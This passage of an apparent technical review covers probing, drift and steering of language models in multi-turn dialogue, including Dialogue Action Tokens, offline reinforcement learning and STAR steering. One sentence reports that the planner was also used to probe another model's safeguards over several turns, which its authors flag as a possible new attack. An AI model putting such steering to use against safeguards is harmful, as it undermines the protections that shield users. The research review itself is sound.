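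In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the estimates the models gave when asked. The study also included a control that the persuasion study lacked, a linear predictor given only the raw facts in the prompt. The predictor nearly matched the probe on an opponent's fixed strategy, which can almost be identified by counting past moves. It stayed near chance on the opponent's type, which takes more inference, so the models had computed information about the type that the prompt did not state directly.

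The models made poor use of the beliefs that probes read from their hidden states. The researchers calculated that choosing the best action given those beliefs would have improved the payoff in about 95% of games. Steering the hidden states towards a particular belief changed the models' actions only weakly. The beliefs also gave too much weight to the first and latest rounds, and drifted further from correct probabilistic updating as a game went on.

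*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a similar gap in price negotiation. Models often understood the other side's preferences well before they reached a deal, but the final price depended strongly on the first price either side proposed and only weakly on how much each side cared about price. This looks more like haggling around an opening price than using an understanding of the other side to prepare a better offer.

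Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied how a model forms a view of its partner within each round of a game. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which writes out its reasoning, play 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. A player scores more in that round by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. The model did not know which of five fixed strategies its partner was following.

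After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers measured which strategy the model attributed to its opponent and which move it favoured. The attribution usually settled before the choice of move. Against an opponent who always defected, the attribution settled after 29% of the reasoning in the median round, and the choice of move after 98%. Against an opponent who copied the model's previous move, the attribution settled after 88%. In 94.6% of the rounds against this opponent that ended with a wrong attribution, the model had made the right one earlier in its reasoning.

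Each round's prompt contained the payoffs and the last ten rounds of play, from which the model formed its view of the opponent anew. One of the five opponents cooperated until the model first defected, then defected for the rest of the game. Playing well against this opponent means giving up the small immediate gain from defecting so that it keeps cooperating. The model often failed to identify this opponent and leaned towards defecting. Das and Dube did not test whether a decision in one round controlled the model's move in a later one, so their results help explain how the model chooses its next move but do not show whether it was also planning later moves.

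### Anticipating what the partner will say

The value of a question depends on the answers it is likely to get, so a model that compares possible messages needs to predict the replies. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can forecast a dialogue from what the speakers think and feel. It gave 14 models two multiple-choice tasks, with four options per question, based on excerpts from real counselling, emotional support and charity persuasion conversations.

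In the first task, a model read the excerpt and inferred a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust. In the second, it saw only descriptions of those six states and had to choose which continuation followed. GPT-5 scored 93% to 95% on the first task but only 15% to 17% on the second, where guessing would score 25%. DeepSeek V3 scored 97% to 99% on the first and 10% to 12% on the second. Gemini 3 Pro was the clear exception, scoring 80% to 87% on the second task.

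Scores so far below chance mean that something led the models to favour wrong answers. GPT-4o had written the wrong continuations to closely resemble the right one. When Yadav and colleagues replaced them with passages from unrelated dialogues, GPT-5's score on the counselling questions rose to about 95%. GPT-5 could use the descriptions to recognise the subject of the conversation, but it couldn't tell the right continuation from other plausible ones.

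People found the forecasts difficult too. The researchers discarded nearly half the questions because the annotators did not agree clearly enough on an answer. On 20 of the remaining questions, a professional counsellor scored 100%, while an expert co-author and Gemini 3 Pro each scored 80%. The questions therefore have defensible answers, but the sample is small and excludes the questions that most divided the annotators.

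Gemini's written reasoning also helped weaker models. Mistral 24B's score on the counselling questions rose from 6% to 60% with Gemini's reasoning, but only to 7% with GPT-5's. The researchers masked references to the answer letters but left in Gemini's arguments against the wrong options, so Mistral may have improved partly by following Gemini's conclusion.

Another check is less convincing. The researchers changed the descriptions so that no continuation fitted, and counted "none of the above" as correct. Gemini scored 80% to 95%, but Mistral 24B scored 97% to 99% despite its poor forecasts. A model can pass this check by tending to reject every option.

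*DialToM* gives some reason to doubt that most of these models could weigh a partner's likely responses several turns ahead. It is weak evidence about ordinary conversation, because the test withheld dialogue that the models would normally see, and their scores rose as the researchers restored it. The models also answered questions about other people's conversations, so a model might fail the test and still have useful expectations of its own partner in its hidden states.

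Spoken dialogue offers an example of such expectations. In *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied models that listen and speak at the same time. They applied the models' final word-prediction step to hidden states from earlier layers to see which words were already likely at those layers.

While a user asked PersonaPlex, one of these models, to compare energy sources and explain "their pros and cons", its middle layers predicted the user's next words. After "their", these layers favoured "own" and "pro", then "and" and "cons". The final layers did not show these predictions because they have to produce the model's own output at every moment, which is mostly silence while it listens.

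Across 100 examples, PersonaPlex's middle layers gave a fairly high probability to the next fragment of the user's speech until the user stopped talking. When a user interrupted the model while it was speaking, these predictions took about 0.6 seconds to return, and the model often missed the first word. Chang and colleagues computed a steering vector from the difference between the model's listening and speaking states and added it when the interruption began. The share of interrupting questions answered correctly rose from 28% to 45%.

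The hidden states thus contained a prediction about another speaker, but only a fraction of a second ahead. It was a single prediction, based on what the user had said so far. To compare possible messages, a model would need a separate prediction for each one, and the anticipation of "cons" doesn't show that PersonaPlex can do this.

### Conversations that drift towards typical endings

Even if a probe could one day predict a model's own behaviour many turns ahead, that would not establish planning, because some conversations may end in similar ways whatever the speakers intend. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, first against copies of themselves and then against other models. They converted each message into a list of numbers that summarises its meaning and style, and subtracted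 the average for its topic.

The debates began in similar places and moved apart, and each model tended towards its own kind of ending. Claude Haiku, for example, increasingly commented on the conversation itself. A judge scored it 0.33 for this on a scale from 0 to 1, and the next-highest model scored 0.12. Repeated runs ended in similar regions, and models still drifted apart when the researchers gave them no side to defend. Ko and Geiping also describe a more dramatic case that Anthropic reported in 2025. When Claude Opus 4 talked to itself, more than 90% of conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude, and then to symbols with very few words.

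One of their measures is weaker evidence than it seems. To show that each model's endings form a separate region, they divided the average squared distance to the nearest other model's endings by the spread of the model's own. They treated any ratio above 1 as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance between two sets equals the squared distance between their centres plus the spread of both sets, so the ratio is always at least 1. Two sets that overlap completely and have equal spread would have a ratio of 2, and four of the eight models had ratios below that. The repeated runs and the differences in style are better evidence of the drift.

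When two different models debated, they usually moved towards each other, but by different amounts. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way from its own usual ending towards its partner's, while Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way. Claude Haiku's partners also commented more on the conversation than they usually did. A hidden state that reflected only which two models were talking would therefore carry some information about how the debate would end.

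A simple rule shows how far such predictions could reach without a plan. Suppose *x* measures how friendly a message is, and each turn moves it 20% of the way towards a typical value *c*:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + 0.2(*c* − *x*ₜ)

After ten turns, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the original distance from *c* remains. An observer who recognises the speakers' style at turn 2, and knows where that style usually leads, can predict turn 12 quite well, even though nothing at turn 2 has to represent turn 12 and the speakers never compare possible futures.

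In a negotiation, the equivalent might be a model that nearly always splits the difference, so that a probe could predict the final price from the two opening offers. Drift does not explain the mid-conversation peaks in the persuasion study, which follow people's stated decisions, but it would be an obvious alternative explanation for any long-range prediction of a model's own turns. In a fair test, the probe would have to predict differences between conversations with the same two models and the same scenario, and do so better than is possible from the text alone.

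The debates had no definite goal, such as reaching a deal or winning a donation, and having one might keep a conversation from drifting. Ko and Geiping also analysed the models' messages, so their work does not show what happens in the hidden states. Drift and planning could occur together. For example, a model might plan its concessions in a negotiation but always end with the same pleasantries.

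### The missing causal test

A literature search up to early December 2026 found no experiment that identified a plan in a model's hidden states at one turn, changed it, and showed that the plan had controlled what the model did at a later turn. The search may have missed an experiment that was described in other terms or kept inside a company. Each of the closest published studies lacks a necessary part of such an experiment.

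*Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) intervened on the layers of a Qwen3 model over a four-turn programming task and found that later predictions depended on more layers and deeper ones. The interventions show how much of the network is involved, but they did not target any particular plan. The model was also processing a transcript that a different model had produced.

*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) separates features of future behaviour from features of behaviour already present in the text, and finds that steering works better when it targets the former. This distinction is the right one for studying planning, but the paper covers a single model's reasoning, without replies from a partner. *REVEAL* (2026) derives a steering direction by comparing records of whole tasks, and applies it before each response. Because the direction comes from that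 comparison, its success would not show that the model had a plan.

More is known about choices a model hasn't stated, and most of the evidence suggests that they don't persist. Baldelli and colleagues tested their theorem about Hangman on four open models. After four turns of a game, they split the conversation into branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they named one of five words that fitted the game so far and asked whether it was the model's word. To pass, the model had to say yes to the word it had revealed and no to the others.

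In these games, a model's choice lasted when the model had written it down. Models that saw only the public conversation passed in 2% to 12% of games. Systems that retrieve notes about earlier messages did no better, passing in 0% to 14%. When the software kept each model's private reasoning between turns, the pass rate rose to between 82% and 98%. A short private note that the model rewrote every turn worked about as well, at 76% to 100%, and took roughly a tenth of the space.

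A model can often work out a useful bargaining plan again from the conversation, but not a secret word. This makes consistent behaviour hard to interpret. Kocakir and Ugurdag demonstrate the problem with a simulation of their number-guessing game. One simulated host chose a secret number at the start. The other never settled on one, and answered each guess by randomly picking a number that fitted all its earlier answers. Players needed 5.92 guesses on average against either host, and nobody could tell from the record of a game which host had produced it.

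A buyer model that worked out a sensible message from scratch at each turn could likewise produce the same transcript as one that followed a plan. Researchers could tell the two apart with the scripted-answer experiment described earlier. They would also have to check that an edit to the hidden states has the same effect later in the conversation, since *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that one intervention can have opposite effects in different contexts.

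## Dialogue Action Tokens: a small trained planner that steers every turn

Researchers can steer a language model towards a conversational goal by attaching a planner they build themselves, without finding a plan inside the model. Dialogue Action Tokens, which Li, Wang and colleagues presented in June 2024, uses a small network that chooses a new intervention before each of the model's turns. The network learns from reward which choices lead to better conversations. The language model's weights stay fixed, which is meant to prevent a long-standing problem with negotiation systems, whose language got worse when researchers trained them to win.

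### How reward training damages language

For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 dialogues in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each person had a private list of item values, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The researchers trained a small recurrent network, an older type of language model, to imitate these dialogues. It wrote fluent messages but gave in too easily, so they trained it further by having it negotiate with a fixed copy of itself.

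After each negotiation, they compared the model's score with its average so far. If the score was above average, they made every word the model had written more likely, and if it was below, less likely. The words near the end changed most. Suppose a model that averages 5 points scores 9 after writing "i need the ball ball". The update makes the model more likely to demand the ball, but also more likely to repeat the word, because a single score is the feedback on both strategy and grammar.

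When both models learned at once, their messages drifted away from human language, so Lewis and colleagues kept the partner model fixed and followed every four updates on reward with one on human dialogues. Some drift remained, and the model's perplexity on human messages, a measure of how badly it predicts them, rose from 5.47 to 5.86, although part of that rise may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse language.

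The reward-trained model beat the imitating one by 7.1 points to 4.2. Against people, it averaged 4.3 points, less than the imitating model's 4.7, because fewer of its negotiations ended in agreement (67.3%, compared with 76.5%). Models trained or run to maximise reward tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The simulated partner often gave in, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

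He and colleagues saw a more complete collapse in their CraigslistBargain task. After they trained a model, word by word, to get a good price, its three most common sentences made up 81.6% of everything it wrote. It almost always opened with "i can pick it up" and then offered its target price. When they rewarded fairness or long conversations instead, three sentences made up all of its messages.

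### Separating strategy from wording

The remedy from He and colleagues was to prevent reward from changing the wording. In their system, a parser uses keyword rules to reduce each message to a short label such as propose(price=150), which they call a coarse dialogue act. A manager chooses the next act. A generator then retrieves a sentence that a person wrote at a similar point in another dialogue, and fills in the price. Reward changes only the manager, which chooses among fewer than ten kinds of act.

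People then bargained with each system and rated how human its behaviour was, from 1 to 5. The table also gives the share of conversations that ended in a deal and the average score in those deals, where 1 means getting the target price. The last column is calculated from the previous two and counts each conversation without a deal as −1, as in training.

| Negotiator | Human-likeness | Deals reached | Score when a deal was reached | Score with failures |
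|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 91% | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Imitation, words | 3.0 | 75% | −0.32 | −0.49 |
| Imitation, acts | 3.3 | 84% | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| Reward, words | 1.7 | 31% | 1.00 | −0.38 |
| Reward, acts | 2.8 | 22% | 1.00 | −0.56 |
| Acts with hand-written price rules | 3.6 | 75% | 0.23 | −0.08 |

The separation kept the language intelligible, but the manager still learned a bad strategy. It would name a price and refuse to change it, because the simulated partner usually gave in after a few turns. This annoyed real people. When failed negotiations are counted, the act-based negotiator did much worse with people after reward training than after imitation alone, on the measure it was trained to improve. Any planner trained with a simulated partner may learn a strategy that works badly with people, even if its sentences are flawless.

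*Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017) replaced the hand-written acts with learned ones. Its model again negotiated over books, hats and balls, and had 50 codes for each set of items. A message's code had to help predict the partner's next message and the likely deal, but not the message's own words, so messages with the same consequences tended to share a code. For example, one code covered both "could i have the books and a ball?" and "i would like the books and one ball".

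One network picked the code and another turned it into a sentence, and reward training updated only the first. The resulting model repeated a message in 1% of dialogues, compared with 12% for a model whose weights were all open to reward training. In negotiations with people, reward training raised the model's score from 5.42 to 6.26, while its language rating fell from 3.68 to 3.60 out of 5.

Those ratings are weak evidence that the separation protected the language, because an ordinary word-by-word model's rating fell even less in the same test, from 3.56 to 3.52. The drop in repetition and the perplexity measurements are more convincing. The perplexity measurements showed that training every weight produced high reward but poor language, while training only the choice of code did not degrade the language.

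### From the conversation to two vectors

Dialogue Action Tokens keeps this division of labour but uses a pretrained language model as the writer. Instead of a code from a list, the planner outputs 64 numbers, which together form its action. Each turn proceeds as follows:

1. The frozen language model processes the scenario and the conversation so far, and the planner receives the last hidden state.
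2. The planner, a small network, converts that hidden state into an action *a* of 64 numbers.
3. A fixed matrix *W* expands the action into two vectors, each as long as the vector that the model uses for a token.
4. The software places these vectors in front of the text, as if they were two extra tokens, and the model writes its message in the usual way.
5. The partner replies, and the planner computes a new action from the longer conversation.

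In a model that uses 4,096 numbers per token, the two vectors have 8,192 numbers in total, so *W* has 64 × 8,192 = 524,288 fixed entries. The vectors don't have to match any real word, and nobody assigns meanings to the 64 numbers. If some combination of them makes the model ask more questions, it has to be found through training.

Li, Wang and colleagues separately examined where to place the vectors. Vectors at the front can change the hidden states of every later token, and so how the model interprets what the seller has said, while vectors placed just before the reply can influence only the reply. The front position requires more computation, because a new prefix invalidates the results stored from the previous turn and the model has to process the whole conversation again.

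### Learning to leave the model unchanged

An untrained planner would produce arbitrary vectors, which could easily disrupt the model's writing. The first stage of training, self-cloning, therefore teaches the planner to have almost no effect. The language model writes replies without any prefix. The planner and the matrix then learn to produce vectors under which the model would still write those same replies, by minimising

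*L* = −Σᵢ log p(*x*ᵢ | *W*π(*h*), *s*, *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *x*ᵢ is the *i*th token of the original reply, *s* is the conversation, *h* is its last hidden state and π is the planner. If a poor prefix lowers a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.1, that token's contribution to the loss rises from 0.69 to 2.30.

After this stage, the steered model writes much as it did before, and the matrix is fixed, so reward can change only the planner. A strange enough prefix could still make the frozen language model write nonsense, but self-cloning prevents this for actions close to those the planner learned to produce. Actions far from those remain untested, so the next stage of training has to stay close to the learned actions.

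### Learning from recorded conversations

Li, Wang and colleagues trained the planner on 10,000 episodes, each a three-round conversation. Each round provides a state, the planner's action, a reward and the next state. Treating each message as one action makes it easier to assign credit. With 60-token replies, a token-by-token method has to divide credit among 180 choices per episode, compared with three for the planner.

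Training on a fixed set of recordings is called offline reinforcement learning. Its characteristic failure, which Fujimoto and Gu (2021) explain in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, is that a system can badly misjudge the value of actions that its recordings don't contain. If the system overrates one of these actions, it learns to prefer that action and can't correct the error by trying it. For a dialogue planner, the overrated action might be a prefix that the language model has never encountered.

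Their algorithm, TD3+BC, uses two kinds of network. The actor chooses actions, and in Dialogue Action Tokens the actor is the planner. The critic estimates Q(*s*, *a*), the value of each action. *SelfBC* (2024), a later paper on offline training, writes out the target that the critic learns to match:

*y* = *r* + γ min(Q₁(*s*′, *a*′), Q₂(*s*′, *a*′))

The target uses the lower of the estimates from two critics, Q₁ and Q₂, to limit overoptimism. The next action *a*′ is the actor's choice with a little random noise added, which keeps the critics from relying on one exact combination of numbers. Suppose a buyer's question earns no immediate reward, and the critics value the next round at 6.3 and 5.1. With γ = 0.9, the target for the question is 0.9 × 5.1 = 4.59. The final round has no next state, so its target is just the reward. Over repeated updates, the reward for a good ending raises the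 estimated value of the earlier messages that made it possible.

The actor learns to maximise

λQ(*s*, π(*s*)) − (π(*s*) − *a*)²

The first term favours actions that the critic rates highly. The second, behaviour cloning (the "BC" in the name), penalises distance from the recorded action *a*. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Suppose an action were a single number, the recorded action was 0.2, and the critic's estimate rose by 0.5 for each unit increase in the action. The best choice would be 0.2 + 0.25λ, which is 0.45 when λ = 1 and 1.2 when λ = 4. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents this balance as the central compromise of offline training.

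Fujimoto and Gu tested the algorithm on simulated robots, where it matched the best offline methods of the time and took less than half as long to run. They also found that, as with every other offline method they tried, a trained policy's performance varied widely from one episode to the next and depended on exactly when training stopped. If dialogue planners behave similarly, a planner with a good average score may still handle some conversations badly.

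### What the Sotopia scores show

Li, Wang and colleagues tested the planner on Sotopia by attaching it to a small Llama chat model. The table gives overall scores with each of two conversation partners.

| Partner | Unsteered model | GPT-4 | Steered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 3.24 | 3.53 | 3.59 |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 3.25 | 3.65 | 3.73 |

The paper concludes that the steered model surpasses GPT-4. The paper's margins of error, based on 50 evaluations and four random seeds, are 68% intervals, which extend about one standard error on either side of the average. The more common 95% intervals would be about twice as wide.

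If the scores are independent, the steered model's lead over GPT-4 is only 0.3 to 0.4 standard errors. If the two systems were equally good, chance would still give the steered model a lead at least this large more than a third of the time. Reliably detecting such a small difference would take roughly 50 to 90 times as many conversations.

The improvement over the unsteered model is more credible, at 1.8 to 2.4 standard errors. If the planner had no real effect, a difference at least that large in either direction would appear between 2% and 7% of the time. The results therefore suggest that the planner helped and brought a small model to about GPT-4's level on this test, but they don't show that it surpassed GPT-4.

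Assuming independence could make the estimated error too large or too small. If the systems faced the same scenarios, comparing them scenario by scenario might give a smaller error. Evaluations that share a seed may resemble one another, which would make the true error larger. The comparison with GPT-4 is also uneven because the planner had learned from 10,000 conversations, while GPT-4 played without such training.

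An overall score also doesn't show which dimensions improved. It averages seven of them, so a gain of 0.35 means 2.45 more points in total across goal completion, relationship, knowledge and the rest. A steered model could earn some of those points by being more pleasant without reaching its goal more often. A model judge's scores wouldn't show whether people would notice the improvement either, given how much GPT-4 overrated the *SOTOPIA-π* model that was trained using GPT-4's ratings.

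Li, Wang and colleagues also applied their method to a model that probes another model's safeguards over several turns. They warn that the method may create a new way to attack models.

### Whether the planner looks ahead

The critic's target includes the value of later rounds, so the planner can learn to accept a worse message now for a better one later. The Sotopia scores don't show whether it learned to do this. They compare the planner with an unsteered model and with GPT-4, and a planner that had only learned to write better individual replies could have scored just as well.

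The missing comparison is a planner trained only on immediate reward, with the same network, self-cloning and 10,000 episodes but with γ set to zero. If it reached the same final scores, valuing later rounds would have made no measurable difference. The experiment would take little extra work, since the conversations are already recorded.

Another useful control would give the model the same pair of prefix vectors on every turn, chosen to maximise reward. These vectors wouldn't depend on what the partner said, so if they worked as well as the planner, the benefit would come from a generally better way of talking rather than from adapting to the conversation.

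Researchers could also look for moves that help only in later rounds by replacing the trained planner with the self-cloned version in the first round only. If this lowered the final score but left the first round's reward unchanged, the trained planner's opening move must have helped later in the dialogue. An example of such a move would be a buyer asking why the bicycle is for sale.

Training episodes last three rounds, which limits how far ahead such preparation could reach. An action in the first round can get credit for the next two rounds, but training includes no example of a concession that helps ten turns later. This may matter little on Sotopia, where GPT-4's goal scores barely changed after the first few turns.

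Even if the planner passed all these tests, it would not compare alternative futures when it chooses an action. During a conversation, it converts one hidden state into one action, without predicting how the partner might reply. It learned to do this through looking ahead during training, the only stage that needs the critic. *CollabLLM* similarly used simulated conversations to train a model that then wrote replies in the ordinary way.

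The method also reveals little about planning in the language model, because it adds a policy from outside rather than editing a plan found in the model. The planner's success suggests that the last hidden state contains enough information about the conversation to choose a useful intervention. But that information could be only about what has already happened, such as the seller's deadline, and not about any message the model was going to write.

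### Fixed vectors trained by reward

Later work outside dialogue makes the constant-prefix control look important. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studies reasoning models in which reinforcement learning trains one steering vector per layer and leaves every other weight fixed. The vectors are the same for every problem. The model generates several answers to a problem, and training adjusts the vectors to make answers with above-average reward more likely. The paper builds on earlier evidence that such vectors can match a fully retrained model. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) also uses constant vectors to study what reinforcement learning changes in a language model, and derives conditions under which a single vector can reproduce most of the effect.

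*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports a similar result for image generation. The researchers froze an image model and used reward to train steering vectors that started at zero. With these vectors, the model's reward rose more than it did in two versions retrained with reinforcement learning. People preferred the steered images to the original model's 60% to 65% of the time, but had almost no preference between the steered images and the retrained models'.

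A constant vector can still have different effects in different contexts, because the rest of the network processes it together with the input. But a planner that applies the same vector every turn can't choose to ask a question in round one and make an offer in round two. If most of the gain from reward training is available without such choices, a higher Sotopia score is weak evidence that the planner is making them well.

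### Assigning credit to the choice itself

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, identify a reason why ordinary steering vectors may fail to change decisions. Suppose a researcher computes a difference-of-means vector from conversations where the buyer asked a question and conversations where the buyer made an offer. If the same text preceded both choices, the hidden state just before the choice was also the same, so the difference there is zero. The states differ only after the buyer has started to ask or to offer. A vector built from those later states may represent the act of asking a question without making the model more likely to ask one.

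The rhyme experiments avoided this difficulty because they compared different first lines, not different choices following the same line.

Poupart and colleagues instead compute the vector from the choices themselves:

*v* = E[(*G* − *b*) ∇ₕ log π(*a* | *s*)]

*G* is the return that followed an action, and *b* is a baseline, such as the average return. The last factor is the direction in which to move the hidden state to make that action more likely. Suppose a buyer asks 40% of the time, with an expected return of 6.3, and makes an offer the rest of the time, with an expected return of 4.54. The average return is 5.24. Asking is 1.06 above average, so the calculation moves the vector towards asking. Offering is 0.70 below average, so the calculation moves the vector away from offering, which also favours asking. The method produces a useful direction even though the hidden state was identical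 in both cases.

They tested this on a simple network that could take either of two routes to a goal. The network took the preferred route 43% of the time without steering, 41% with a difference-of-means vector and 82% with their vector. Retraining the network raised this to 86%. In chess, they used 40 puzzles to build a vector for each of three tactics, and each vector still worked when they applied all three together.

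In Poupart and colleagues' simulated football experiment, a vector trained to encourage passing raised one team's completed passes from 6.0 to 29.8 per match. The team's goal difference showed no improvement, going from 0.2 to −0.4 with wide variation between matches. Similarly, a vector could make a negotiator ask more questions without improving its deals. They did not test the method on language models or conversations.

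### Successors that steer text and speech

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) steers a single response. It adds a separate vector to the model's final hidden state at each token position, and searches for vectors that increase a reward for the finished response while keeping the model close to its usual behaviour. Because the reward comes at the end, it can reflect what an early vector makes possible later in the response. No partner speaks in between, so the optimisation doesn't have to handle unexpected replies.

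*Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (Li, Lang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest successor to Dialogue Action Tokens in conversation, a system for models that discuss images. Before each token, a policy network picks one of 128 learned codes, which the language model uses to choose that token. Reward training changes only the policy network, and the policy explores 128 options at each step, compared with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens in ordinary training.

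The researchers tested this on role-play and personalised conversation, using Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. A model judge's scores were 4% higher on average than with reinforcement learning on the words themselves. The codes contain much less information about later text than the term "latent action" may suggest. They were learned by training one network to choose a code when given the next token, and another to reconstruct that token from the code and the preceding text. The reward covered only one response of about 200 tokens, so the policy had no incentive to prepare for later turns.

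Like Dialogue Action Tokens, *Latent-IM* (2026) works at the level of conversational moves, but for speech. A small controller reads a frozen speech model's hidden states from the previous turns and predicts whether the next move should be, for example, an acknowledgement, a question or a full reply. It then steers the model towards that move and a suitable length. It does not steer the choice of move for full replies, which the model produces more reliably without that steering.

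The controller learns to predict the next move in recorded dialogues, without any reward for how they turn out. It can therefore learn when speakers usually ask questions, but not which questions lead to better outcomes. Of the methods described here, only Dialogue Action Tokens trains a steering policy on rewards from several rounds of conversation.

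## Adding fixed directions for empathy, bargaining and personality

A simpler alternative to a trained planner is to choose one vector in advance and add it at the same strength in every turn. This takes a few dozen examples of the wanted behaviour instead of thousands of conversations, and it needs no reward. In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) used this method to try to make a model more empathetic in text-message conversations and better at negotiating on CraigslistBargain. They released the paper in November 2025. In a heavily revised 2026 version, they call the method STAR (Steering via Attribution and Representation).

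The same three researchers had first tried the idea on emotional tone alone, with small effects. In *Conversations*, Niranjan, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) reported that steering towards emotional support raised a score for joyful words from 0.125 to 0.135. STAR added bargaining, longer conversations and human ratings.

### Choosing where to add the vector

STAR begins by looking for the layer and the tokens where an edit has most influence. Chebrolu and colleagues wrote 64 short exchanges that stop just before a revealing word. In one, the first speaker says that floods have destroyed entire villages, the second begins "That's", and the empathetic next word is "devastating". In a contrasting exchange, the first speaker says that a child was killed in the protests, and the insensitive next word is "fine". The score *m* measures how strongly the model prefers the wanted word:

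*m* = log p(wanted word) − log p(unwanted word)

Ordinary activation patching from the first exchange to the second would need a separate run for each location, or 640 runs with 32 layers and 20 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all 640 changes in *m* from one run on each exchange and one backward pass, which calculates the gradient, or how sensitive *m* is to each number in each hidden state:

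estimated change in *m* = (*h*⁺ − *h*⁻) · ∇*m*

Here *h*⁺ is the hidden state from the wanted exchange and *h*⁻ is the corresponding state from the unwanted one. Suppose they are (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). The difference *h*⁺ − *h*⁻ is (1, −2), so the estimated change in *m* is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The estimate assumes that *m* changes in proportion to the edit, which may not hold when the two states are far apart.

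Of the 32 layers, the highest-scoring was layer 2 for emotional support and layer 3 for emotional disclosure, in which the model talks about its own feelings. In both cases the influence was concentrated in the last 15 tokens. For counter-offers and politeness in bargaining, the highest-scoring layers were 2 and 4, and the influence was spread over the whole prompt.

Chebrolu and colleagues describe these as the places where each trait originates, but the effect may simply come from the different words in the two exchanges of a pair. The earliest layers encode little more than which words are present, so copying a state from layer 2 is close to changing the prompt. That would affect the next word even if only much later layers detected that the situation called for sympathy.

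Some of the bargaining prompts also have little to do with what a buyer should do. In one, someone asks whether $120 would be acceptable for an item listed at $150, and the desired reply is that this is definitely "possible". The seller makes this concession, but STAR steers the buyer. Another bargaining prompt is about the structural causes of crime.

### Building the vector and setting its strength

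The vector for each trait is the difference between the model's mean activations, at the chosen layer, on texts that show the trait and on texts that don't. The researchers wrote one contrasting pair of texts for each trait. According to the first version of the paper, GPT-4 then added at least ten more examples of each kind.

They then tried strengths from 0.5 to 4 on 100 held-out examples from each domain. In emotional dialogue, going from 2.0 to 2.5 improved the emotion score by only 0.04 but raised perplexity by 64%, a sign that the text was becoming less natural, so they chose 2.0. In bargaining, the agreement score rose from 0.41 to 0.78 before the text degraded, and they chose 2.5.

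The agreement rate is a risky guide to strength, because a buyer can always get a deal by paying the full price. A buyer who offers $200 every time for a $200 bicycle has a perfect agreement rate but gains nothing by bargaining.

STAR's three baselines were the unsteered model, the model instructed to behave in the desired way, and "global" steering, which adds the same vector at every layer and token. The comparison with global steering is meant to show the value of choosing where to add the vector. But each layer passes its hidden state on to the next, so adding a vector 32 times changes that state far more than adding it once. Global steering may therefore do worse because of its strength rather than its location. Adding the vector once, in a randomly chosen layer, would be a fairer control.

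### Empathy in one reply and in two

In the single-turn test, Llama-3.1-8B wrote the next reply in 11,002 text-message dialogues, with and without steering. In the first version's tables, the score for first-person pronouns rose from 0.45 to 0.50 with the emotional-support vector, and the score for words about listening from 0.30 to 0.32. With so many dialogues, even differences this small can be statistically significant. Steering had a clearer effect on whether a classifier called the reply positive or negative, but this still corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1 between steering and sentiment.

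The differences from the instructed model were far larger. That model's first-person score was only 0.03, and it used few emotional words of any kind, despite instructions to be supportive. It probably followed instructions poorly. The group's earlier paper specifies the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, and STAR appears to use the same version. Beating this baseline is therefore weak evidence that steering would beat a prompt given to an ordinary chat model.

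For longer conversations, the researchers used 1,102 of the dialogues. Mistral-7B-Instruct played the other person, and Llama replied twice. They switched the vector on or off separately for each of Llama's replies, which gives four schedules: off both times, on only for the second reply, on only for the first, and on both times. (Notes in the revised appendix describe the schedules as steering one or both speakers, but the method section states that only Llama received the vector.)

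The revised paper reports that steering had much larger effects over several turns than in a single reply. Its main example is a reported rise in friendly politeness of 0.46 over several turns, compared with 0.021 in a single reply. The first version reported that the effects were weaker in longer conversations.

The choice of baseline probably explains the large figure. Positive sentiment rose from 0.33 with the instruction to about 0.78 with steering, but it was also about 0.78 with neither. The gain therefore came from removing the instruction. The first version's tables fit this explanation. In the longer emotional conversations, steered replies did not differ significantly from unsteered ones on any of the six politeness features, for either support or disclosure, but they differed significantly from the instructed model's replies on five of the six.

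Human ratings support steering more strongly, at least for single replies. Three people rated each of 200 emotional replies from 1 to 5 on content, fit with the conversation, emotional quality and naturalness. The table shows the overall average and the rating for naturalness.

| Condition | Overall | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| One reply, steered with STAR | 3.53 | 3.50 |
| One reply, global steering | 2.76 | 2.85 |
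| One reply, unsteered | 2.54 | 2.38 |
| One reply, instructed | 2.20 | 2.00 |
| Two replies, on both times | 3.44 | 3.41 |
| Two replies, on then off | 3.37 | 3.88 |
| Two replies, off then on | 3.16 | 2.88 |
| Two replies, off both times | 3.08 | 3.19 |
| Two replies, instructed | 3.21 | 2.90 |

In single replies, STAR's overall lead over the instructed model and over global steering was statistically significant. The paper lists no significant lead over the unsteered model, although that gap (0.99 points) was larger than STAR's lead over global steering. Such differences are hard to establish with only 10 to 46 replies per condition.

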